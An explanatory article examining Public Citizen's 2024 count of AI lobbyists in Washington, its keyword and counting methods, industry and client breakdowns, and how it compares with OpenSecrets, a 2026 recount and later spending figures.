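# Public Citizen's 2024 report on AI lobbyists in Washington

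## What did Public Citizen count, and how large was the rise?

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen published *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a study of US federal lobbying, on 29 May 2024. Luyi Cheng, then a researcher in the group's Congress Watch division, and Mike Tanglis, then the division's research director, wrote it using the disclosure reports that lobbyists must file with Congress, for the years 2019 to 2023. Their main finding was that companies, trade groups and other organizations made 3,410 lobbyist hirings on AI-related issues in 2023, 120 percent more than in 2022. The study counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client as one hiring, so a person who works for five clients counts five times. By Cheng and Tanglis's count, 85 percent of the hirings served corporations or corporate-aligned trade groups.

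Public Citizen is a national nonprofit with more than 500,000 members and supporters. It lobbies and litigates on subjects from product safety to campaign finance, and it is not neutral on AI. One of its field managers registered as a lobbyist in Virginia in January 2024 and listed AI among the declared matters, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's page *Public Citizen*. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 report, urged Congress to set "enforceable, sector-specific guardrails" and to reject blanket preemption, a federal rule that would override state AI laws. The group's stance is a reason to read words like "descend" and "exploded" as advocacy. The numbers come from public records, so an outsider can check them, at least roughly.

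### The filings

The records exist because the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a federal law, requires lobbyists to register and to report every quarter on their clients, subjects and government contacts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which House and Senate officials issue jointly, defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Research and preparation for the contacts count toward the 20 percent.

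Registration also depends on quarterly lobbying income or spending. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less, and an organization with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less. These thresholds are adjusted for inflation every four years. In 2023, the last year in the Public Citizen data, they were $3,000 and $14,000, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Threshold Increases by $1,000* (2021). Anyone who exceeds the threshold has 45 days to register.

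In one of the guidance's examples, the chief executive of a defense contractor flies to Washington to talk to a Pentagon official about renewing a contract, but spends less than 20 percent of the quarter on lobbying. The company must include the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its lobbying expenses, but it does not have to name the executive as a lobbyist. A count of the lobbyists named in filings therefore mostly covers people who regularly lobby as part of their job.

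Each quarter, the lobbying firm or organization files a report called an LD-2. The filer picks a general issue code, describes the specific issues in free text, selects the chambers of Congress and the agencies its lobbyists contacted, and names every lobbyist active in that issue area. A single dollar figure, rounded to the nearest $10,000, covers all the lobbying for that client, whatever the subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' list of codes has 79 entries, with separate ones for tobacco, railroads and the computer industry, but none for AI, so anyone looking for AI lobbying has to search the free text.

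Cheng and Tanglis cite a lobbying report that the US Chamber of Commerce, a general business trade group, filed for the fourth quarter of 2023. The copy kept by the U.S. Senate (2024) lists $19.08 million in lobbying expenses for those three months. The filing covers torts, aerospace, banking, taxes and many other subjects, with most of the AI material under TEC, the code for telecommunications. There the Chamber listed the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act (H.R. 3369), the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. The same entry also covers robocalls, net neutrality, broadband permits and the business practices of cloud computing providers. It names 15 lobbyists, both houses of Congress and 20 federal agencies. The filing doesn't show which of the 15 worked on AI or for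 how long, and the form has no line for the position a client took.

Other filers give much less detail. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2024) that the attorney William Moschella signed for the same quarter describes the work under the science code only as "Government programs relating to artificial intelligence". It lists nine lobbyists for that work, including the former senator Mark Pryor. It lists the same nine and one more under the defense code, for work on AI in the defense budget.

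### The counting rule

Cheng and Tanglis began with all the disclosures in the House database for 2019 to 2023. They kept those whose lobbied issues contained one of their keywords, which included "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" and "facial recognition", and then removed false matches. They call the remaining category AI-related issues. They do not explain which matches they removed, or how many.

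The choice of keywords affects what the totals mean. "Autonomous" brings in lobbying on self-driving cars and drones, which began well before the public had heard of ChatGPT and probably accounts for a good part of the lobbying in the earlier years. The parentheses in "(AI)" are presumably there because the bare letters also occur in words like "aid" and "airline". The search will also miss some synonyms. Under the automotive code, for instance, the Chamber wrote of "automated vehicle technology", which contains none of the four terms. The Chamber is still counted because its telecommunications entry contains several matches, but the search could miss a client that used only that phrase. Nor does the search distinguish between lobbying for different purposes. In a database maintained by the news organization ProPublica, one client's filings from 2023 onward list "mitigating catastrophic risks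 from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence" as a subject. This matches the same keyword as the Moschella filing's request about government AI programs.

The last step was to count each pairing of a lobbyist and a client once per year, no matter how many entries or quarterly reports it appeared in. The two entries in the Moschella filing list 19 names, but nine people appear twice, so the entries count as ten hirings. A lobbyist with two clients counts twice, and the report gives the example of a person hired by both Apple and Oracle. If Apple also hired a second AI lobbyist who had no other clients, the total would be three hirings but two lobbyists.

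Under this rule, the 2023 total was 3,410 hirings of 2,136 individual lobbyists, or about 1.6 clients each. Cheng and Tanglis explain the difference below their chart. But the figure appears as "more than 3,400 lobbyists" in their key findings and in Public Citizen's press release, *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*. Most readers will take that to mean 3,400 people.

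The word "hired" can also be misleading. Under the LDA, an organization with lobbyists on its own staff is its own client. A staff lobbyist who has worked there for ten years therefore counts as hired in the first year the employer lists that person on an entry that mentions AI. The LD-2 lets filers mark lobbyists they are naming for the first time, and the Chamber marked none of the 15 people in its telecommunications entry that quarter. Some of the growth in 2023 very likely came from people who already lobbied for a client and added AI to their list of subjects, but the published figures don't show how much.

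### The figures for 2019 to 2023

The first two columns of figures below are from Cheng and Tanglis, and the third divides hirings by clients.

| Year | Clients | Lobbyist hirings | Hirings per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 270 | 1,394 | 5.2 |
| 2020 | 297 | 1,619 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 262 | 1,535 | 5.9 |
| 2022 | 272 | 1,552 | 5.7 |
| 2023 | 566 | 3,410 | 6.0 |

The number of clients rose from 272 in 2022 to 566 in 2023, an increase of 108 percent. Hirings rose from 1,552 to 3,410 over the same period, an increase of 120 percent.

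These percentages do not depend heavily on the base year, because the figures changed little over the four earlier years. Even compared with 2020, the busiest year before the jump, the number of clients rose by 91 percent and the number of hirings by 111 percent.

The third column suggests where the growth came from. The average client had 5.7 lobbyists on AI-related issues in 2022 and 6.0 in 2023, an increase of about 6 percent, while the number of clients more than doubled. Nearly all of the rise in hirings came from organizations that had not declared the subject the year before, and very little from larger teams. (This is an average over two different sets of clients, so it does not rule out that some of the older ones expanded a lot.)

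The 120 percent figure is the growth in hirings, not in the number of individual lobbyists. Cheng and Tanglis give the number of individuals only for 2023, so a comparable growth rate can't be calculated from their report. The 2026 recount by Tanglis and O'Grady, which uses a slightly wider definition, implies that the number of individuals rose by about two thirds.

### Washington in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring Congress was holding hearings on AI. Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023) lists Meta, Google, Amazon, the Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association as already lobbying on AI that June. Bills followed, including the CREATE AI Act, on shared computing resources for researchers, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, and S. 3312. One outside firm named all three in its filings for OpenAI,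 which are collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and S. 3312 also appears in the Chamber's report.

On 30 October President Biden signed his executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". It assigned work to much of the executive branch, which gave lobbyists more offices to lobby. The Commerce Department, for example, had to produce guidelines and standards for AI safety, and the Department of Health and Human Services had to set up a task force. Within days the White House budget office was asking for public comments on draft rules for the government's use of AI, and the Chamber listed the draft rules among its lobbying subjects for the quarter.

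Cheng and Tanglis attribute the surge in lobbying to both the spread of AI and the executive order. The order can explain only part of the rise, since it came with two months of the year left. In their quarterly figures, the number of lobbyists who reported contacting the White House on AI-related issues was already climbing before October. Some of those lobbyists may have been trying to shape an order they knew was coming, as Biden's staff had been meeting regularly on AI strategy since at least June. Annual totals cannot distinguish that motive from general alarm or excitement about ChatGPT.

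OpenAI did not lobby Congress until the fourth quarter of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law, and its first in-house lobbyist, Chan Park, joined from Microsoft that October. Axios (2024) put the company's lobbying spending for all of 2023 at $260,000, as much as the Chamber of Commerce spent on lobbying, across all subjects, in a little over a day at its fourth-quarter rate.

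## Which industries, companies and government offices did it name?

Most of the 566 clients in the 2023 total were outside the tech industry. Cheng and Tanglis assigned each client to one of 17 industries according to its main business. Tech came first, with 99 clients and 699 lobbyist hirings, about a fifth of all hirings. The table below lists the industries in order of hirings, and the last column shows hirings per client.

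| Industry | Clients | Lobbyist hirings | Hirings per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | 99 | 699 | 7.1 |
| Advocacy | 63 | 425 | 6.7 |
| Financial services | 53 | 383 | 7.2 |
| Transportation | 52 | 285 | 5.5 |
| Manufacturing | 28 | 237 | 8.5 |
| Media | 43 | 235 | 5.5 |
| Healthcare | 28 | 179 | 6.4 |
| Defense/security | 30 | 168 | 5.6 |
| Education | 53 | 156 | 2.9 |
| Telecommunication | 15 | 140 | 9.3 |
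| Pharmaceuticals | 23 | 139 | 6.0 |
| Services/product retail | 23 | 125 | 5.4 |
| Consulting | 21 | 87 | 4.1 |
| Labor/trade union | 12 | 79 | 6.6 |
| Utilities/natural resources | 8 | 33 | 4.1 |
| Research | 9 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Government | 6 | 17 | 2.8 |
| Total | 566 | 3,410 | 6.0 |

The industries rank differently by number of clients than by number of lobbyist hirings. Education and financial services each had 53 clients, but education made well under half as many hirings. Telecommunications made nearly as many hirings as education with only 15 clients.

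The text around the table has a few errors. Cheng and Tanglis write that tech made up about 16 percent of clients, but 99 of 566 is 17.5 percent. They rank transportation sixth by number of clients, but it is fifth. The web version of the report also gives 54 financial services clients in the text and 53 in the table. These errors don't affect the main findings, but they suggest that nobody checked the text very closely against the numbers.

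The report assigns each client to only one industry, which is a bigger limitation. Amazon, for example, is both a retailer and a cloud computing company, and Axios noted that its lobbying in late 2023 extended to autonomous vehicles, e-bikes, telehealth and payment processing. Cheng and Tanglis acknowledge that some clients could fit in several industries, but they don't list the one they chose for each client, so readers can't tell whether the 30 hirings by General Motors are in the transportation row or the manufacturing row.

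### What carmakers and defense contractors wanted

The industry counts don't show why a bank or a hospital would lobby on AI. For financial services, Cheng and Tanglis point out that JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Citi and Visa all announced generative AI products in 2023. The four companies plausibly had an interest in regulation, but this doesn't show what any of them asked for. The report is more specific about self-driving vehicles and defense.

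On self-driving vehicles, Cheng and Tanglis cite the Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group backed by large tech and self-driving car companies, which was pushing for wider regulatory exemptions so that companies could put many more of these vehicles on the road. General Motors had similar aims. Its *2023 U.S. Political Engagement Overview* describes work in Congress to update federal safety standards for self-driving vehicles, expand the exemptions that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can grant, and clarify which rules are federal and which belong to the states. Its *2024 U.S. Political Engagement Overview* mentions legislation to raise the legal cap on the number of exemptions for vehicles without controls for a human driver.

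General Motors' lobbying report for the first quarter of 2023, in the U.S. Senate's database, mentions autonomous vehicles but does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Under the automotive code, it lists "autonomous vehicles" alongside fuel economy, electric vehicle tax credits, hydrogen and vehicles for use on the moon. An entry under the copyright and patent code also mentions autonomous vehicle technology. The two entries name five different lobbyists. At least early in the year, General Motors was in the data because of the keyword "autonomous". The match is fair because self-driving cars are a form of AI, but car safety standards have little to do with the debate that ChatGPT set off.

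In the defense industry, 30 clients made 168 lobbyist hirings. Cheng and Tanglis single out Anduril Industries, a maker of autonomous military systems and one of the 20 largest clients in their data. They note that in August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator Initiative, which relies heavily on autonomous drones to counter Chinese missiles. A few months later it published a strategy for adopting AI faster, and in early 2024 the Navy awarded Anduril a contract for AI-powered underwater vehicles.

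Lobbying records also suggest an interest in federal budgets. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Anduril Industries Inc* includes Will Todd among the company's outside lobbyists. He is a former staff member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills. A defense lobbying report in the U.S. Senate's database lists "unmanned and autonomous systems" in the spending and authorization bills for fiscal year 2024, along with rocket motors and foreign military sales. One of Anduril's own reports to the Senate uses the same phrase and gives its subject as funding and policies for such systems and for border technology. Public Citizen counts a defense contractor's lobbyists the same as any others, though a contractor that wants the Pentagon to buy more drones may have no view on how Congress should regulate chatbots.

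### The ten largest clients

| Rank | Client | Type | Lobbyist hirings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US Chamber of Commerce | Trade group | 81 |
| 2 | Intuit | Tax and accounting software | 64 |
| 3 | Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | 60 |
| 4 | Business Roundtable | Trade group | 42 |
| 5 | Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | 35 |
| 6 | Information Technology Industry Council | Trade group | 33 |
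| 7 | Adobe | Design software | 31 |
| 8 | American Property Casualty Insurance Association | Trade group | 30 |
| 9 | General Motors | Cars | 30 |
| 10 | Verizon | Telecommunications | 29 |

These ten clients made 435 hirings, or 12.8 percent of the total. None of them mainly develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Microsoft and Amazon come closest, having invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, but their large lobbying operations also covered many other issues. The Business Roundtable was lobbying on AI by mid-2023, according to Politico Pro, months before OpenAI began.

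The ranking partly reflects how much an organization lobbies overall. An organization with dozens of lobbyists can rank higher by adding a line about AI to its lobbying reports. The Chamber of Commerce led all groups in federal lobbying in 2023, and AI was one of its subjects alongside taxes and immigration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Meta, US Chamber Post Top Lobby Tabs as ’24 Races Brew* (2024). Cheng and Tanglis found that 15 of the 20 biggest spenders on federal lobbying had lobbied on AI.

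Intuit, which makes TurboTax, is the most surprising name near the top. In 2023 it was fighting Direct File, a free tax filing service from the Internal Revenue Service. Sludge's *Intuit Overhauls Lobbying Roster Following IRS Direct File Announcement* (2023) reported that the company spent more than $2.8 million on federal lobbying in the first three quarters and was heading for a record year. It also reported that new Intuit lobbyists began to appear in public records on 17 October. Cornerstone Government Affairs, a large lobbying firm that Intuit added during the tax fight, registered to work on intellectual property, data privacy, artificial intelligence and tax administration, according to The Hill's *Bottom Line*.

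Another outside firm, the Madison Group, listed "AI and innovation to benefit consumers and small businesses" among its lobbying subjects for Intuit in the first quarter of 2023. In the filings collected by ProPublica, that line does not appear in the firm's reports for 2022 or for the second and third quarters of 2023, and the firm's work for Intuit ended on 31 August. The four keywords that Cheng and Tanglis published would not match the line, which contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "(AI)", so the firm's lobbyists may not be among the 64. Intuit surely had some interest in AI policy, but many of its lobbyists were probably in Washington mainly to talk about tax.

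The Business Roundtable, a trade group for the chief executives of large companies, more clearly lobbied on AI regulation. Its fourth-quarter report, also in the U.S. Senate's database, mentions AI in two of its 14 entries. One covers AI's effect on the workforce and its use in employment. The other lists Biden's executive order, the CREATE AI Act and S. 3312. Together they name 14 different lobbyists. The total of 42 covers the whole year and would include lobbyists from any outside firms.

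Both general business groups in the top ten also published their views. In March 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber's AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* (2023) called for a "risk-based regulatory framework", which generally means stricter rules for riskier uses. In June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, supporting a voluntary framework and praising the AI risk management guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. In July, the Business Roundtable thanked the same senators in its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science & Transportation Leaders on Responsible AI* (2023) for a meeting where it had briefed their staff on how its members used the NIST guidance.

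These groups also represent some of the companies further down the list. General Motors had its own lobbyists and also belonged to two of the four largest clients, the Chamber and the Business Roundtable, paying each between $200,000 and $500,000 in dues in 2022. The company says it doesn't agree with every position of the groups it joins.

### The 85 percent figure

Cheng and Tanglis classed 85 percent of the hirings as serving corporate interests. Only five of the 50 largest clients, none of them in the top ten, fell outside that category. Two were hospitals, the Mayo Clinic and the New York and Presbyterian Hospital. The others were the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions; AARP, which represents older Americans; and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

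Cheng and Tanglis argue that even a nonprofit client may have corporate ties. The Mayo Clinic signed a ten-year partnership with Google in 2019 to use its cloud platform, and in 2023 it agreed to pilot Google's AI tools for searching medical records and helping doctors with diagnoses. These ties give the clinic a stake in rules that affect those tools, but they are weak evidence that it lobbied on Google's side. A hospital that buys AI might want the seller to be liable for mistakes, for example, and the report has no information on what the clinic asked for. Cheng and Tanglis still list the clinic as non-corporate, so it doesn't count toward the 85 percent.

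If 85 percent of the hirings were corporate, about 510 were not. But in the industry table, the rows for advocacy, education, labor, research and government add up to 700 hirings, or 20.5 percent of the total. Cheng and Tanglis must have coded at least about 190 of these as corporate. The number is probably somewhat higher, because the two hospitals' hirings are presumably in the healthcare row and among the 510.

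A likely explanation is that the table has no row for trade groups, so the Chamber and the Business Roundtable, which represent companies from many industries, may be counted under advocacy. Those two alone made 123 hirings. The education row could also include companies that sell to schools. But Cheng and Tanglis do not show how they classified each client or give a rule for deciding when a group is "corporate-aligned", so readers cannot confirm this from the report.

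Even if all 700 hirings in those five rows were non-corporate, most hirings would still be corporate, at 79.5 percent. Counting the whole healthcare row, which doesn't include drug companies, as non-corporate too would lower the share to about 74 percent.

### The White House and the agencies

Lobbyists also report which parts of the government they contacted. Cheng and Tanglis counted each lobbyist once per client, per office, per year. They grouped smaller agencies under their parent departments, so contact with the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services counts under Health and Human Services. The table lists the ten offices with the most hirings, and the last column divides each figure by 3,410.

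| Office | Lobbyist hirings, 2023 | Share of all hirings |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3,314 | 97% |
| House of Representatives | 3,283 | 96% |
| White House | 1,117 | 33% |
| Department of Commerce | 574 | 17% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 364 | 11% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 364 | 11% |
| Department of the Treasury | 362 | 11% |
| Department of Transportation | 349 | 10% |
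| Department of Defense | 342 | 10% |
| Federal Trade Commission | 298 | 9% |

Ten more agencies had at least 100 hirings each, from the State Department with 240 to the General Services Administration with 103. Nearly every lobbyist in the data reported contact with both chambers of Congress, so the differences are informative only from the third row down. The White House had almost twice as many hirings as any department. Commerce unsurprisingly came next, since it includes NIST, and the large trade groups were already promoting NIST's guidance before the executive order gave the department more AI work.

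Hirings of lobbyists to lobby the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, an increase of 188 percent. (The press release gives 921 for the fourth quarter, but only 931 matches the percentage.) Cheng and Tanglis connect the rise to the executive order and write that the order also increased lobbying of other agencies it gave tasks to.

The order came a month into the fourth quarter, so it could have affected the figures for earlier quarters only if lobbyists anticipated it. On 12 October, Politico reported in an article cited by Cheng and Tanglis that the order would use the government's buying power, which gave federal contractors a reason to lobby before it was signed. Disclosure reports cover a full quarter, so they don't show whether a meeting took place in early October or in December.

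Some clients did lobby on the order. The Business Roundtable named it in its fourth-quarter report and, in the same entry, listed the Executive Office of the President among the offices it contacted. General Motors had listed that office in the first quarter, but in an entry that combines autonomous vehicles with electric vehicle tax credits.

Some of the rise may also come from lobbyists who added AI to their subjects during the year. If their entry already listed the White House, they would join the White House count even if they contacted it no more than before. Comparing the White House figures with total hirings in each quarter would help separate this effect from a real shift toward the White House, but Cheng and Tanglis give the totals only by year.

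## Do the numbers hold up against other and later counts?

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, ran its own search of lobbying reports, and Public Citizen re-examined the same years in its 2026 follow-up. Both found that AI lobbying surged in 2023, so the main finding of the 2024 report holds up. But OpenSecrets found far fewer organizations and much faster growth than the 2024 report did, and the follow-up shows that the number of people involved grew considerably more slowly than the number of hirings.

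### OpenSecrets' count

OpenSecrets searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives OpenSecrets' total for 2023 as 460 organizations, more than 190 percent above 2022. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, gives 158 organizations for 2022 and 451 for 2023. These figures almost certainly come from the same series, and the 2023 total probably changed a little as late and corrected reports came in. Cheng and Tanglis counted 272 clients in 2022 and 566 in 2023, an increase of 108 percent.

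Public Citizen counted 114 more clients than OpenSecrets in 2022 and between 106 and 115 more in 2023, so the gap hardly changed. Adding the same number to both years lowers the growth rate a lot when the starting number is small. An increase from 158 to 460 is 191 percent, but adding 110 to each year makes it an increase from 268 to 570, or 113 percent.

Most of the extra clients were probably lobbying on self-driving vehicles, drones or facial recognition, which Public Citizen's keywords cover and OpenSecrets' do not. That lobbying was well under way in 2022. For example, OpenSecrets' search probably missed General Motors' report for early 2023 because the report mentions only autonomous vehicles. OpenSecrets' list isn't just a subset of Public Citizen's, though, since a search for "AI" alone would catch the Madison Group's work for Intuit.

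Neither growth rate is wrong. OpenSecrets' 190 percent better reflects lobbying on the debate that ChatGPT set off, but it also depends more on the words used in lobbying disclosures. If a carmaker lobbied on autonomous vehicles in 2022 and added the word "AI" to the same entry in 2023, OpenSecrets would count it as a new organization, but Public Citizen would not.

OpenSecrets counted 648 organizations for all of 2024, up 41 percent from 458 in its updated figures for 2023. Some outlets reported a rise of 141 percent, presumably because 648 is 141 percent of 458. In Public Citizen's follow-up, the number of clients rose 38 percent in the same year, from 594 to 821, so the choice of keywords made little difference to the growth rate by then.

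Counts for part of a year can mislead because organizations keep joining the total until December. An ABC News story published before the November 2024 election said that the number "grew slightly to 462 in 2024". *AI Lobby Expands* puts growth in the first half of that year alone at more than 20 percent. In July 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cited a Financial Times count of more than 500 organizations, about half of what Public Citizen later found for the full year.

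### Public Citizen's recount

For the follow-up, Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House records from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, data centers, and a few other terms such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". In 2025, 90 percent of the lobbyists they found had mentioned artificial intelligence or a variant of the term. They merged some subsidiaries with their parent companies, so Waymo's lobbying counts as Google's. The percentages in the table below are based on OpenSecrets' total number of federal lobbyists, and the last column divides the number of hirings by the number of individual lobbyists.

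| Year | Individual lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Lobbyist hirings | Clients | Hirings per individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 1,669 | 315 | 1.27 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 1,617 | 283 | 1.27 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 1,672 | 304 | 1.26 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 3,555 | 594 | 1.61 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 4,792 | 821 | 1.55 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 6,110 | 1,024 | 1.71 |

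The recount for 2023 is only slightly higher than the original, with 145 more hirings and 28 more clients. Tanglis and O'Grady attribute the higher figures to data centers, which the 2024 report did not include. Because the wider search added proportionally more to 2022, hirings now rise by 113 percent from 2022 to 2023 instead of 120 percent. The recount is a useful check on the keywords but not an independent one, because the same group ran a similar search on the same records and Tanglis worked on both reports.

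The number of individual lobbyists rose 66 percent, from 1,332 in 2022 to 2,210 in 2023, while hirings rose 120 percent. Hirings grew faster because the average AI lobbyist represented more clients on the subject, 1.61 in 2023 compared with 1.26 in 2022. Lobbyists at outside firms, who often serve many clients at once, probably account for most of that increase.

Tanglis and O'Grady consider hirings the better measure because a count of people shows no change when a lobbyist goes from five AI clients to ten. That is true, but the lobbyist has no more hours in the week, and may hold shorter meetings for each client or one meeting on behalf of several. So the 113 percent increase in client relationships involving AI probably overstates the growth in lobbying work.

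The headline numbers of the two reports are also easy to misread together, because the "more than 3,400 lobbyists" of 2024 are hirings and the "more than 3,500 lobbyists" of 2026 are people. On the recount, the number of individuals rose by 62 percent between 2023 and 2025 and the number of hirings by 72 percent, but a reader comparing the headline numbers would conclude that AI lobbying grew by only about 5 percent. Tanglis and O'Grady add to the confusion in the follow-up by writing that clients "hired 1,672 lobbyists" in 2022, when by their own count only 1,332 people lobbied on AI.

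Corporations and corporate trade groups made 5,016 of the 6,110 hirings in 2025, or 82 percent, compared with 85 percent in the original report for 2023. The other 1,094 hirings were more than twice the roughly 510 non-corporate hirings in 2023. If the two reports sorted clients the same way, unions, universities and advocacy groups expanded their AI lobbying faster than companies did, from a much lower base.

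The US Chamber of Commerce again came first in 2025, with 91 hirings, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, Intuit with 51, and Amazon and Adobe with 48 each. Meta was outside the top ten in 2023, so it made at most 29 hirings that year. General Motors and Verizon, both in the top ten in 2023, are not among the 31 largest clients that Tanglis and O'Grady list for 2025. That list includes several companies closer to the AI industry, such as the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, the data company Scale AI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but still does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

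The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centers, the new category, grew fastest, from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025, an increase of 497 percent. (The web version wrongly gives 449 percent.) The follow-up also attributes 30 percent of all AI lobbyists to software companies, but their 1,448 hirings are 24 percent of the total. The higher figure seems to leave out non-corporate clients.

### Relabelling and missed lobbying

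All these counts depend on what lobbyists write in a free-text box, and lobbyists have good reasons to write "AI". Cheng and Tanglis say lobbyists treat AI policy as a "goldmine". In Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, said of people with a background in tech policy that "you've probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist". Greta Joynes, who chairs a large firm's telecommunications and technology practice, said in the same article that she now talked about AI issues every day but had not been doing so two years earlier.

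Most of the AI lobbyists added in 2023 were probably existing lobbyists who took up the subject. The number of AI lobbyists rose by 878 between 2022 and 2023, while OpenSecrets' count of all federal lobbyists rose by only 250, from 12,663 to 12,913. Newcomers could account for more than 250 of the 878, because some people leave lobbying every year and others replace them.

Some of the growth may still reflect real changes in what lobbyists discussed. A hospital lobbyist who used to discuss medical devices and now discusses AI diagnosis has taken up a new subject. But readers can't tell from the filings whether a lobbyist did that or just applied a fashionable term to the same work.

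The search also often misses relevant lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that some clients who wrote "energy infrastructure" were probably lobbying on data centers, and their search leaves those clients out. Google's $3.4 million disclosure, for example, mentions data centers once, and only foreign ones, according to Spotlight PA (2026), but the company also lobbied on the electricity grid. Google still counts as an AI client, but a lobbyist who worked only on the grid would not appear among its 45 AI hirings.

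The data center keyword brings in companies with little connection to AI policy. Spotlight PA found that Ecolab, which sells cooling and water services, spent more than $400,000 lobbying on the water and energy efficiency of data centers. It is hard to say whether this is AI lobbying. It qualifies under the rules of the 2026 count, but under the 2024 rules it would qualify only if the company also used one of the other keywords.

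### What the forms don't record

A mention of AI also doesn't show how much work a lobbyist did on it. Moore (2026) wrote in *AI Boom on K Street* that more than one in four federal lobbyists were "pushing AI-related agendas". The data support only the weaker claim that a quarter of them listed AI at least once during the year among their other subjects. The time they spent on it may have ranged from a single afternoon to every day. Some of the lobbyists and agencies named in an entry that mentions AI may have had nothing to do with it.

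The missing positions matter even more for the corporate share, since companies often want opposite things. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The association wants strong copyright protection against AI companies that train their models on music. Its lobbyists would presumably count as corporate in Public Citizen's data, like OpenAI's. The 82 percent figure means that most AI lobbyists worked for businesses, but they may not all have been pushing against regulation.

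Adding a line to the form for the client's position wouldn't fully solve the problem, because much lobbying involves no specific request. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at a software trade group, told the Associated Press that educating members of Congress was "the primary thing that we do". Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said in the same story on ABC News that such briefings build trust because the lobbyist isn't asking anyone to support or oppose a bill. Public statements are an imperfect substitute too, since many companies, according to Henshall, take a cooperative stance in public but act differently in closed-door meetings.

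Some influence doesn't appear in the filings. Bloomberg Government reported that the AI defense company TurbineOne works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its messaging strategy, but the firm has not registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees. Data center companies have also turned to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the commission. His consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition in the stakeholder process of PJM Interconnection, a large grid operator, but Tanglis and O'Grady's count doesn't include that work.

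### Spending in 2025 and 2026

AI lobbying revenue has also grown. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government. They had earned almost $420 million since 2019, nearly $300 million of it after the start of 2023. That leaves roughly $120 million for 2019 to 2022, or about $30 million a year, less than a quarter of the 2025 figure. Public Citizen's count of hirings in 2025 was 3.7 times its 2022 level.

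The two measures agree fairly well, but relabelling other lobbying as AI work would inflate both the number of lobbyists and the money. Like Public Citizen, Bloomberg Government searched filings for keywords, including "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". It then added up all the income that firms reported on the matching filings, even if a fee was mainly for tax work. Its 2025 ranking attributed 100 percent of one small firm's revenue to clients with AI interests, because the firm's clients were Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber.

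The $130 million also leaves out lobbying by companies' and trade groups' own staff, and it can't be combined in one series with a newer figure. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) puts AI-related revenue at more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent in a year. That growth rate implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record of $37 million in the last quarter of that year. The two analyses must have used different methods or data, so at least part of the apparent jump from $37 million to $53 million in one quarter isn't real growth.

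Company totals avoid the keyword problem, but they cover lobbying on every subject. Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's lobbyists also worked on online child safety and privacy. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts total first-quarter spending by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade groups at $20 million.

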